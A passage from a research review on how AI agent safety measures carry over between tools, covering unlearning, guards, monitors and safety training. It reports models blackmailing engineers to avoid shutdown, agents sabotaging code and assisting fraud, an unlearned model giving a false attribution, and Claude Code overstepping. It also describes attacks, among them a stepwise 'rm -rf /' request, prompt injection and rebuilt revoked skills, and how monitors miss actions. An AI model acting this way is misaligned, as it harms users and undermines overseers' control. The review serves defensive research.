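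The original models also scored higher with tools, because they could look up things they had never known, so not all of the unlearned models' improvement is recovery of forgotten facts. A fairer test compares the original and unlearned models under the same conditions. On books, unlearning cut the 4B model's score by 74% without tools and 31% with them, a transfer ratio of 0.42. The ratios for the other four rows are 0.13, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.02. In the 8B model, unlearning halved the score without tools and made almost no difference with them.

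Chen and colleagues then trained the unlearned model in a second stage, using simulated tools. The model made four attempts at each question, and a judge model scored them. On questions about forgotten material, refusing scored +1, searching for the answer without exposing anything scored −0.5, searching and turning up related information scored −1, and revealing the answer scored −2. On other questions, the judge rewarded correct answers and penalised needless refusals. Training then raised the probability of attempts that scored above the average of the four for that question.

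The second stage worked well in all five rows. On questions about people, tools now added only 2.4 points to the 4B model's score. But the agent called a tool on 63.6% of questions about forgotten material, down from 76.6%. The scoring may partly explain this. If the four attempts earn +1, −0.5, −1 and −2, their average is −0.625. The fruitless search, which earns −0.5, is above that average, so training makes it more likely too.

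The second stage therefore mostly changed the model's disposition. The model often still searched, but it was less likely to report the answer. In one example, it asked which "King" the user meant. In another, it credited an H. P. Lovecraft collection to Ramsey Campbell and said outside knowledge confirmed this. A false answer and an honest refusal count equally toward the forgetting score, which is a serious flaw if developers use the score to train deployed agents.

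The new disposition was also incomplete. When the prompt told the agent to retrieve information before answering, the 4B model's score on questions about people rose from 47.5 to 59.6. The second stage lowered the score on questions kept out of training from 52.6 to 36.8, but this check covered only 19 questions about Stephen King.

### When search makes answers worse

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that access to a search tool lowered models' scores on forgotten material. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on facts about 200 invented authors, then used three methods to unlearn 5% of the facts (the forget set). One method, GD, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Another, KL, also uses gradient ascent but keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. The search tool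 read a fixed set of local pages.

| Model and method | Forgotten facts, no tools → search | Retained facts, no tools → search | Used search on forgotten facts | Empty answers on forgotten facts, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GD | 43.5 → 16.4 | 48.7 → 24.8 | 96.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KL | 47.9 → 16.9 | 50.4 → 24.8 | 96.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 27.0 → 14.5 | 34.4 → 15.2 | 41.5% | 0% |
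| Qwen3-8B, GD | 20.9 → 4.1 | 32.0 → 5.3 | 78.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, KL | 16.8 → 14.9 | 19.1 → 18.7 | 60.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 21.9 → 10.7 | 24.7 → 15.1 | 73.5% | 29.0% |

The average score on retained facts halved, from 34.9 to 17.3. The agents had become worse at answering in general, so their lower scores on forgotten facts are not evidence of better forgetting.

This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because recovering a fact takes several steps:

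chance of recovery = chance of searching × chance that the search returns the fact × chance that the answer reports it

Suppose an agent searches for 80% of facts, finds 90% of those it searches for, and correctly uses 90% of those it finds. It then recovers 65% of facts. If it searches for only 40% and correctly uses only 30% of those it finds, it recovers 11%. Chen and colleagues' agents were able to use their tools, since search raised the unlearned 4B model's score from 52.6 to 60.6 on related facts that it was meant to keep.

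Differences in training may explain why Lin and colleagues' agents could not use the search tool effectively. By default, their method updates all of a model's weights, whereas Chen and colleagues trained small add-on matrices for their tests about people. Lin and colleagues suggest that altered knowledge in the weights conflicted with the search results. But they never gave the original models the search tool, so the problem may have existed before unlearning.

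It's also unclear whether the search index contained the forgotten facts. The paper describes an index covering all 200 authors, but according to a figure caption, the pages and stored memories contain no record of the forgotten author. The results with memory fit the caption better, since adding stored memories raised scores on retained facts by 21.9 points on average but on forgotten facts by only about 4. If the pages also lacked the forgotten facts, search could not have recovered them, however well the agents used it.

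The metrics differ too. Lin and colleagues used token F1, which penalises extra words:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "Portland, Maine" and the model writes "Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine", Chen and colleagues' recall measure gives 1, but F1 gives about 0.44. Longer answers after a search could therefore explain part of the drop, but not the empty answers.

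Unlearning seems to affect how often models use tools. The NPO version of Llama searched less than half as often as the other two versions, and the gap was almost as large on retained facts. The original model wasn't included in the comparison, so this shows only that the methods differ. Chen and colleagues did include the original model, and found that unlearning generally increased tool calls on forgotten material.

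One of Lin and colleagues' agents regained much of the knowledge it had lost. Of the three unlearning methods, KL gave Qwen the lowest score on forgotten facts without tools (16.8) but the highest with both memory and search (36.9). The agent searched on only 0.5% of these questions, so the increase must have come from its stored memories. Developers who chose KL because of Qwen's direct answers would have picked the worst of the three methods for that agent.

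### Skills and preferences that survive outside the weights

An agent's abilities also depend on files, saved memories and the registry that lists its tools. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after an operator removes a skill from that registry. The agent may be able to rebuild the skill from old transcripts, helper scripts or memory entries, using basic tools such as those for reading and writing files. Changing the model's weights would not remove this leftover material.

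The revoked skill came back in all 88 simulated attacks when the agent had no defence. This is unsurprising, because the researchers built each case around usable material left over from the skill. Their defence tracks material derived from the skill and checks it before the agent saves it, registers it as a tool or runs it. They report that the defence cut successful attacks to 10 of 88 (11.4%).

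That figure probably overstates the protection. According to the published rates, the defence blocked only 13 of the benchmark's 160 cases and logged another 73 without stopping them, so most of the 78 attacks counted as prevented were apparently only logged. The results for an earlier version are consistent with this, with 22 attacks counted as prevented, 13 cases blocked and 9 logged. If only blocked attacks counted as prevented, about 85% would have succeeded.

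*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that such leftovers can influence an agent's actions without appearing in what it says. The agent chose between two similar providers after the user had withdrawn an earlier objection to one of them. An agent that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the researchers deleted the saved record of the objection, the agent still avoided the provider every time but never mentioned the objection. Rewinding the session to before the objection and replaying the rest brought the rate back to 32%.

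### From one tool to another

Almost all of this evidence is about transfer from chat to tool use. It does suggest, though, that the information a tool returns matters more for unlearned knowledge than the action the tool performs. A payment tool is unlikely to supply an unlearned hacking technique, but a browser can, and the agent can then use the technique in the shell. Removing knowledge may therefore offer little protection for any type of action if the agent can search the web, unless the operator restricts that access.

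Chen and colleagues ran one test of transfer between tools, in which they replaced several search and lookup tools with others of the same kind without retraining the model. The second stage cut the score on forgotten facts by 27% with the new tools, compared with 31% with the originals. That is good transfer, but all of these tools retrieve information. The researchers also tried four unfamiliar kinds of tool, including flight booking and a mock shell, but only on harmless tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell from 92.5% to 87.5% after the second stage.

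No published study appears to have used unlearning to remove a model's ability to do something with one tool, then tested whether the model could still do it with another. Cheng and Amiri remove the ability to use particular tools, but don't test whether the model can do the same job by other means. Shan and colleagues come closer, since their agents rebuild a revoked skill with other tools, but the model itself never unlearned the skill.

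To test directly whether unlearning carries over between action types, researchers could train a model to forget how to use a file-management tool to change who can open a company's files. They would then ask it to make the same change through the shell and through a settings page in a browser. The model would need to be able to make the change all three ways before unlearning, and it should not be able to look up instructions. If it failed only with the file-management tool, it would have forgotten that tool's commands but kept the underlying skill. If it failed all three ways but could still do other jobs with the shell and browser, the unlearning would have carried over.

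## Safety training and learned defences tested on new tools

A learned defence can work nearly as well on new tools as on the tools used to build it, at least when the threat stays the same. In the most direct tool-to-tool test, a defence fitted on file operations kept 93% of its effect in eight other tool domains, but only about 40% against prompt injection. The evidence on training the model itself is more mixed, and the main studies didn't hold out any tools for testing.

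### A defence fitted on files

In one multi-request attack that Dai and colleagues study, a malicious user asks an agent for a helper function that returns "rm -rf" (a command that deletes a folder and everything in it), then for another that returns "/" (the top-level folder). Finally, the user asks the agent to join the two and run the result. The danger is clear only from the requests taken together.

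Their defence, ReDiR, relies on the model's own refusals. The researchers stated the goal of each of 55 file-system attacks as a single explicit request and sampled eight answers from the model. They kept the refusals that ended the task in the correct format. Then they trained an encoder to produce the same refusal when the goal was spread over the original conversation.

The encoder is a copy of the agent's model with small add-on matrices. It reads the conversation so far, followed by eight learned vectors that act as blank slots. Its activations at those eight positions, h₁ to h₈, form a compressed summary of the risk. The software rescales each one to the usual length of the vectors that represent words:

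z = m × h ÷ ‖h‖

where m is the median length of the model's word vectors. If m is 2 and h is (30, 40), which has length 50, then z is (1.2, 1.6). The agent's model, whose weights never change, receives the eight z vectors as if they were extra words at the end of the conversation. It then writes its next action, and the process repeats before every later one.

Training minimises

loss on safe answers + 3 × change on harmless conversations

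The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to give the safe answer. The second grows as the model's predictions on harmless conversations move further from its original predictions, which discourages needless refusals.

Dai and colleagues compared ReDiR with two earlier defences. MAGE uses a separate model that records safety-relevant events and checks each proposed action against that record. ToolShield has the agent try its tools on safety test cases in advance, then gives it written lessons from those trials. The researchers limited all three to the same 55 file-system tasks, then tested them on 295 attacks in eight other domains, including a command line, a database, a discussion site and online shops.

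The table shows attack success for Qwen3.5-9B, with relative reductions and transfer ratios calculated from the published rates.

| Defence | Attack success, files | Attack success, new domains | Relative reduction, files | Relative reduction, new domains | Transfer ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.7% | 59.0% | – | – | – |
| ReDiR | 2.9% | 6.1% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| MAGE | 46.4% | 25.4% | 0.39 | 0.57 | 1.47 |
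| ToolShield | 66.7% | 51.9% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.01 |

MAGE has the highest transfer ratio because it did poorly on files, and it still let through four times as many attacks as ReDiR in the new domains. ToolShield's ratio is close to 1 because it had little effect in either setting. The test also puts ToolShield at a disadvantage, since it normally explores each new tool before use.

ReDiR transferred at least as well in the other two models. No attack succeeded against Ministral-3-8B in any domain, and the transfer ratio for Gemma-4-E4B was 1.08.

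The file-system scores cover all 70 tasks in that domain, including the 55 used for fitting. This probably inflates the defences' scores on files, which would make transfer look slightly worse than it is.

On the other hand, two of the new domains weren't fully held out. Dai and colleagues chose some of ReDiR's settings, such as the number of learned vectors, partly on command-line and database tasks. Some of these choices had large effects. In one comparison on 30 harmful tasks, giving extra weight to the first 8 words or word fragments of each safe answer instead of the first 16 raised attack success from 0% to 43.3%.

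Transfer is still good, however, when those two domains are left out. Across the 155 attacks in the other six domains, which played no part in fitting or tuning, attack success fell from 67.7% to 5.8%, a relative reduction of 0.91.

In the new domains, the defended Qwen agent deliberately stopped before any harm occurred in 92.5% of attacks, which suggests that the defence didn't simply make it worse at using tools. Counting deliberate stops is useful because an agent can also avoid harm by failing at the task. About a fifth of attacks on the undefended Ministral agent ended in neither harm nor a deliberate stop, often a sign that the agent couldn't finish the job.

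ReDiR may succeed largely because the right response to these attacks is always to refuse and end the task, whichever tool the agent is using. Slutzky and colleagues argued that safety transfers poorly because the safe action changes sharply from task to task. Here it stays the same, so the encoder has to recognise danger in new domains but doesn't have to work out how to use a new tool safely. An agent that must pay the right supplier and avoid the wrong one faces a harder problem.

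### Harmless tasks in the new domains

MAGE's low false-positive rate carried over less well than its protection. It refused none of 20 harmless file tasks and none of 10 in Notion, a note-taking application, but it refused 3 of 10 in the PostgreSQL database and 2 of 10 on the command line. ReDiR and ToolShield refused none of the 50 harmless tasks.

These samples are very small. If MAGE's true false-positive rate were the same in every domain, there would still be about a 7% chance of all five refusals falling outside the file tasks. ReDiR refused none of the 30 harmless tasks in new domains, but its true false-positive rate there could still be as high as about 10%. The five web domains had no harmless tasks, so the results can't show whether any of the defences would obstruct ordinary work there.

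Judging by the reported average times per task and per action, the undefended Ministral agent took about 11 actions per harmful task, and about one with ReDiR. Since early requests in these attacks often look innocent, the defended agent may have been stopping before it had much evidence of harm. It didn't refuse everything, as it still completed 54.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 56.7% without the defence. Conversations that begin like an attack but turn out to be harmless would better test whether it stops too early.

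### The same defences against a different threat

All the attacks in the tool-to-tool test came from a malicious user and followed the same few patterns. The next table adds the results for AgentDojo's injected instructions, again as relative reductions for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Defence | Files, malicious user | New domains, malicious user | AgentDojo, injected instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReDiR | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
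| MAGE | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ToolShield | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

ReDiR lost much of its effect on AgentDojo, where the threat, the tools and the surrounding software were all new. New tools alone weakened it very little, so most of the loss probably comes from the new threat, the new software or both.

The type of threat may matter because ReDiR trained the agent to stop when the user's requests add up to something harmful. Under prompt injection, the agent should instead ignore the planted instruction and continue the user's task, which ReDiR's training examples didn't include.

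MAGE shows the opposite pattern, with far better results on injections than on the attacks it was trained for. An injected action usually departs from what the user asked for, so a monitor with notes on the conversation can compare the two. In the attacks it was trained for, the user asked for every step. MAGE also achieves some of its success on AgentDojo by sacrificing performance on ordinary tasks.

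Whether new threats or new tools are harder for a defence therefore depends on what the defence looks for. Parts of the same defence can also differ. In Luo and colleagues' shell experiment, the steering worked on injected instructions, but the probe meant to trigger it was unreliable.

### Guards on unfamiliar websites

A guard can encounter unfamiliar actions even when the tool stays the same, because one browser can reach a shop, a bank or a social network. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,939 browser actions from 193 websites, which human annotators labelled as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions, such as sending an email, posting a public review or deleting an account, have significant or irreversible consequences.

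The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to predict these labels from a screenshot with the target button or field marked. They then tested it on four groups of actions.

| Test actions | Number of actions | Accuracy after training | High-risk actions caught, before training | High-risk actions caught, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New actions on familiar sites | 495 | 86.7% | 20.2% | 83.2% |
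| New sites of familiar kinds | 650 | 87.8% | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| Rarely visited sites | 143 | 84.6% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| Social and entertainment sites, absent from training | 1,669 | 75.2% | 22.3% | 66.8% |

The guard's performance changed little on new websites if it had seen similar ones. On new kinds of website, it missed a third of high-risk actions. GPT-4o-mini, which was not trained on the risk labels, caught 66.3% of these actions in one of its two input formats, though it was much less accurate than the guard overall (45.9%). Training still helped the guard tell the three risk levels apart, but gave it almost no advantage over GPT-4o-mini in catching high-risk actions.

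On the new kinds of site, a smaller guard that read the page's text instead of a screenshot caught 76.5% of high-risk actions, more than the most accurate guard did, but its accuracy was only 68.4%. It may have caught more just because it flagged more actions.

Zheng and colleagues found that guards often judged a button by its wording. For example, one guard labelled a "Checkout" button high-risk even though clicking it didn't necessarily place an order. Guards also flagged intermediate steps in a passport application, although only the final "Submit" button had lasting consequences. Wording helps only where sites use similar words for similar actions, which could explain the drop on social and entertainment sites.

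### A guard that records what the user allowed

Results on phone apps were better. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, trained small guards for agents that operate a phone through its screen. They built or adapted 32 apps so that the software recorded what each action changed, and kept nine out of training. The test apps covered activities such as messaging, stock trading, travel booking and controlling a car.

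| Guard | Violations blocked, familiar apps | Violations blocked, held-out apps | Blocked too early, familiar apps | Blocked too early, held-out apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 76.7% | 76.0% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| LFM2.5-VL-1.6B | 62.8% | 56.4% | 2.3% | 4.4% |

The Qwen guard did almost equally well in familiar and held-out apps, but the second of its two training stages helped mostly in familiar ones. After the first stage, in which it learned to imitate a larger model's judgements, it blocked 67.4% of violations in familiar apps and 73.0% in held-out ones. The second stage, which rewarded correct decisions, added 9.3 points in familiar apps but only 3.0 in held-out ones.

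The guard's design may explain why it transfers better than one that relies on the wording of buttons. It keeps a running record of what the user has authorised, including details that the agent had to look up. If the user asks the agent to send money to a phone number given in a message, the guard records the number when the agent reads it and can flag the action if the agent later selects a different recipient. It stores on-screen instructions separately, so an advertisement can't add to the user's permissions.

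The researchers tested this record on 35 pairs of identical actions, with only one action in each pair authorised by the user. A guard with the full record blocked the unauthorised action and allowed the authorised one in 22 pairs. Without the record of permissions, it did both in only 7. Keeping the permissions available also made a large difference in Ying and colleagues' experiments, and a record of permissions has the same purpose in a banking app as in a messaging app.

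The Qwen guard still blocked 15.7% of harmless runs at least once, which could be very annoying on a phone. Zhang, Li and Chen don't report this rate separately for familiar and held-out apps, so the guard's ability to avoid false positives may have transferred less well than its protection did.

They also tested the guard on GhostEI-Bench, another set of 110 phone tasks in which the surroundings contain attacks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58, because the guard explains each block and the agent can then resume the user's task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because an attack that the guard interrupts halfway counts as partial. Whether those 18 matter depends on what the agent had already done, since a half-completed form may be harmless but a sent message is not.

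### Taking dangerous tools away

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts a guard on the server that supplies an agent with tools. Before a tool call runs, the guard predicts what the call will change. It can block the call, or let it run and remove tools that would become dangerous afterwards. For instance, if the agent creates a cryptocurrency account and receives its private key, the guard can remove the email tool so the agent can't email the key to anyone.

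The researchers trained the guard in simulated environments, with tools from AgentHarm and ToolEmu, another agent safety benchmark. Without training it further, they then tested it on Agent-SafetyBench, whose environments were new to it. GPT-4o was the agent. The table shows the percentage of safe outcomes for each risk and the relative reduction in unsafe outcomes.

| Risk | No defence | SafeMCP | Relative reduction in unsafe outcomes |
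| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making a system or service unavailable | 2% | 48% | 0.47 |
| Harmful or vulnerable code | 78% | 90% | 0.55 |
| Physical harm | 8% | 77% | 0.75 |
| Loss of property | 14% | 67% | 0.62 |
| Leaking sensitive data | 17% | 75% | 0.70 |
| Producing unsafe information | 100% | 100% | – |
| Spreading misinformation | 19% | 83% | 0.79 |
| Breaking laws or ethical rules | 11% | 80% | 0.78 |
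| Average | 31.2% | 77.6% | 0.67 |

On ToolEmu, the guard raised GPT-4o's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99, a 98% reduction in unsafe outcomes. Relative to that reduction, the transfer ratio on Agent-SafetyBench is about 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks define safety differently.

Transfer was weakest for actions that make a system unavailable, where the guard eliminated fewer than half of the unsafe outcomes. But these categories describe harms, and each can involve several tools. A low score for property loss, for example, doesn't show whether the guard did poorly on payments or on file deletions.

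The Agent-SafetyBench results also lack a matching test of usefulness, which is a serious gap for a defence that removes tools. On ToolEmu, GPT-4o's usefulness score fell only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22, but those tools were not new to the guard. Wang and colleagues describe transfer between domains without extensive local data as a goal for future work.

### How ordinary agent training weakens refusals

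Guards leave the agent's model unchanged, but developers also train the model itself, and training on one skill can undo earlier safety training. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on successful examples of harmless web browsing or coding, with no intent to make the models less safe. They then gave the web agents harmful web tasks and the coding agents harmful coding tasks.

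| Model | Training | Harmful tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
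| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training. Hahm and colleagues call this misalignment, but greater competence explains part of it, especially on the web. Before training, the three open models completed only 2–5% of harmless web tasks, so they probably failed at many harmful ones because they lacked the skill. After web training, two of them refused slightly more often but still completed two to four times as many harmful tasks as before. The coding results are better evidence that training weakened safety, because refusals fell in all five models.

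Because each agent faced harmful tasks only in its own domain, the study doesn't show whether training on web browsing makes a model less safe when it writes code. But a small experiment in the study compares one intervention across two types of action. Llama's refusals usually began with "I cannot" or "I can't", so the researchers forced the trained Llama agents to begin every response with "I can't".

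| Llama agent | Harmful tasks completed, without → with "I can't" | Harmless tasks completed, without → with "I can't" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web | 76.2% → 0% | 22.4% → 10.3% |
| Code | 63.4% → 48.1% | 84.3% → 46.8% |

The same two words stopped every harmful web task but only about a quarter of the harmful coding tasks. They also prevented a larger share of the useful coding work than of the harmful coding work. The two agents came from different training runs, so the tools may not be the only reason for the difference, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a trick that works in the browser will work elsewhere.

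Hahm and colleagues then developed a method that searches for a better opening phrase. A language model proposes phrases, and the search keeps those that do best on a few harmful and harmless tasks. On average, these phrases raised refusals by 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents, with a loss of only 1.8 points on harmless tasks. The researchers chose phrases using tasks from each domain, so the results measure how well the method works when refitted to a domain, not how well a phrase transfers between domains.

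### Safety training that lasts

Plaut (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. The study used ToolEmu's 144 tasks, in which another model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky if the agent acts carelessly. In one task, the user says a patient needs a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't say what the new dose should be. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the patient's record.

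All 19 open models that Plaut tested did poorly on safety at first. Those scored by the study's main open evaluator averaged between 1.2 and 1.8 out of 3, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5. The four models that Plaut went on to train had already received safety training from their developers. Their low scores are further evidence that such training often carries over poorly from chat to tools, although the agents in this study mainly needed to ask questions or check facts, and refusing would often have been wrong.

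Plaut trained the four models on pairs of recorded runs, teaching each model to prefer the run with the higher score. The first round rewarded safety and the second rewarded helpfulness. To measure how much of the first round survived, Plaut calculated

persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training alone) ÷ (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

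If a model scores 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.3 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, its persistence is (2.3 − 1.5) ÷ (2.5 − 1.5), or 80%. The models tested averaged 84% and ranged from 64% to 105%. After safety training, Qwen answered the metformin request by asking for the dose.

Helpfulness training may have been too weak to undo much of the safety training. The models were already fairly helpful, with average scores of 2.2 to 2.7 out of 3, so the second round had little room to improve them. Plaut says this explanation is unlikely but can't be ruled out. With the order reversed, only 4–11% of the gains in helpfulness survived safety training, which supports the idea that safety training was the stronger of the two.

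Across all the training methods, models that became safer generally became less helpful (linear fit, R² = 0.77). Training for safety and helpfulness together didn't avoid this tradeoff, even though the training data included runs that did well on both.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Hahm and colleagues, who took models that developers had already safety-trained, probably mostly in chat, and then trained them to use tools. Plaut did both rounds of training with tools. Safety learned through tool use may survive further tool training better than refusals learned in chat. But the two studies also used different training methods and different kinds of danger, so neither can confirm this. Repeating Hahm and colleagues' training on Plaut's safer models would test it fairly directly.

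Plaut randomly assigned half the tasks to training and half to testing, and didn't reserve any tools for testing. The 84% therefore describes how well safety lasted through more training. To measure transfer between tools, one could use the same data but keep every task involving, say, medical records or email for the test.

### Teaching the reasons as well as the behaviour

Anthropic's researchers found that training a model to advise other people can change how the model itself acts. In their earlier work, some AI models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In a follow-up on older Claude models, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), they trained a model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero.

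This is transfer from conversation to action. The model is trained on examples in which it only advises a user who has a problem, then tested in situations where it has the problem itself and must decide what to do.

Safety training seems to work better when it includes explanations. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses without any ethical reasoning cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while including the reasoning cut it to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice data also achieved about the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of text that imitated the test.

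Training directly on cases like the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits, as one would expect if the model had learned to handle only one kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues also had some success with training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about AI systems that behave well.

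Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from people who work on these models, and the update includes no experiment that could be compared with the May results.

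The two statements are compatible. *Teaching Claude Why* includes an example of poor generalisation, from training that imitated the test, and one of much better generalisation, from training on ethical advice. Lindsey's remark suggests that Anthropic cannot yet count on the better results.

The test of fictional dilemmas may also have become too easy to be informative. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems, in which frontier models acting as agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers.

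Blackmail, fraud and sabotaged code differ in more than the tools they require, so even this wider set of failures can't show how ethical training transfers between action types. A more useful test would keep the dilemma fixed and vary only the means. For example, an agent trying to avoid being shut down could threaten an engineer by email, change a file through the shell or pay for a server to run a copy of itself. If training on advice reduced all three about equally, that would be good evidence that the model had learned something broader than how to behave in one familiar scenario.

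## What separate oversight of each action type costs

If developers can't assume that a defence carries over from one type of action to another, they may have to oversee each type separately. That could mean building a defence for every type, testing one shared defence on every type, or asking a person to approve certain types of action. All of this takes computing power, but unsafe test examples and people's attention are much scarcer.

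### Building a defence for every type

Dai and colleagues measured the resources needed to build and run the three defences they compared. They report the computing used for building in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the chips that run AI models.

| Defence | GPU-hours to build | Extra memory | Seconds per action, Qwen3.5-9B | Seconds per action, Ministral-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
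| None | – | – | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| ReDiR | 38.14, once | 3 MiB | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| MAGE | 60.55, once | 8,417 MiB | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| ToolShield | 1.88, repeated for new tools | None | 11.5 | 5.1 |

ToolShield took 1.88 GPU-hours for the file system. If every other tool domain takes the same amount, ToolShield needs less computing than ReDiR's 38.14 GPU-hours for up to 20 domains and more from the 21st. It would match MAGE at about 32 domains.

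ToolShield and ReDiR use about the same amount of computing for 20 domains, but ToolShield was far less effective. Suppose each domain faces 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed. At the rates for Qwen (12% for ToolShield and 90% for ReDiR), ToolShield would stop about 240 of the 2,000 attacks using 37.6 GPU-hours, and ReDiR would stop about 1,800 using 38.14.

Building a separate ReDiR for each of 20 action types would take about 763 GPU-hours, or roughly $2,300 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Together they would need about 65 MiB of memory, compared with over 160 GB for 20 copies of MAGE's model. People's time would probably cost more than the computing, because someone has to write attack tasks for each tool, set up a safe copy of the tool and check the training examples.

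ReDiR also has to be built once per model, so a developer who replaces the agent's model will probably have to rebuild the defence. When Dai and colleagues built the encoder from a smaller Qwen model and kept the other settings the same, attack success on 30 harmful tasks rose from 0% to 16.7%. When the example refusals came from Kimi-K2.5, another developer's model, attack success rose to 36.7%.

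The delays are small for one action but add up. ReDiR shortened harmful tasks by 53.3% on average because the agent stopped early, but it doesn't shorten harmless tasks this way. On Qwen, an extra 2.5 seconds per action would add about two minutes to a harmless task of 50 actions. MobileGrail, the phone guard that Zhang and colleagues built, takes a median of 4.7 seconds to check one action on a phone. They measured a similar time, 5.1 seconds, for a much larger model in the cloud.

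### Running one monitor or all of them

A developer with 20 monitors, one for each action type, can send each action to the monitor for its type or run all 20 on every action. Suppose each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent.

| Harmless task of 50 actions | One monitor per action | All 20 monitors on every action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks performed | 50 | 1,000 |
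| Chance of a false alarm on one action | 1% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm in the task | 39% | Over 99.9% |

Even with one monitor per action, a 1% false-positive rate would interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-action tasks if errors were independent. To interrupt only 5% of them, the rate would have to be about 0.1% per action. Real errors tend to cluster, since an odd file name may set off the same monitor repeatedly. Gao gives limits that hold without assuming independence. With 50 checks at 1% each, anywhere from 1% to 50% of tasks could be interrupted.

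Sending each action only to the monitor for its type avoids most of these false alarms, but the system must first identify the type. The simplest way is to use the tool's name. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, the documentation for a software kit for building agents, does this in its examples. The kit runs checks in a fixed order, so a quick rule can block a call before a slower language-model check begins.

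A tool's name can be misleading, however, because a shell can also send mail or move money. Suppose every monitor misses 1% of unsafe actions of its own type and half of all others. If 5% of unsafe payments go to the wrong monitor, the overall miss rate for payments is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%

The routing errors cause most of these misses, and better monitors for payments would not prevent them.

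Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts actions by their likely effects instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. The first covers actions that only read or search, and the second covers edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. Actions in both tiers run without a check. The third tier covers shell commands, web requests and most other actions, which all go to one classifier.

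The classifier works in two stages to save computing. A quick yes-or-no check wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check with written reasoning then reviews only the flagged ones, which cuts the false-positive rate to 0.4%. At that rate, about 18% of harmless 50-action tasks would still have at least one false alarm if errors were independent. A false alarm usually leads only to a retry, because Claude looks for another way to continue. The slower check also raises the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped.

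Skipping checks on "safe" action types can let through actions that should be stopped. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test in which researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to clean up old branches of a code project. Of the 142 actions that the system should have stopped, 115 (81%) went ahead. Machine Heart reports that many of these were file edits that never reached the classifier, so the 81% partly reflects the decision not to check edits.

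### Testing one shared defence on every type

A developer who uses one defence for every action type still has to test it on each type. The calculation that gave 59 harmless cases for a 5% false-positive rate also applies to misses. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 unsafe examples with no misses, because 0.99ⁿ first falls below 5% at n = 299. Testing 20 action types would take about 6,000 examples.

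The number depends heavily on how strict the developer wants to be.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Unsafe examples per type | Total for 20 types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate below 10%, no misses in the test | 29 | 580 |
| Miss rate below 1%, no misses in the test | 299 | 5,980 |
| Miss rate below 1%, one miss allowed in the test | 473 | 9,460 |
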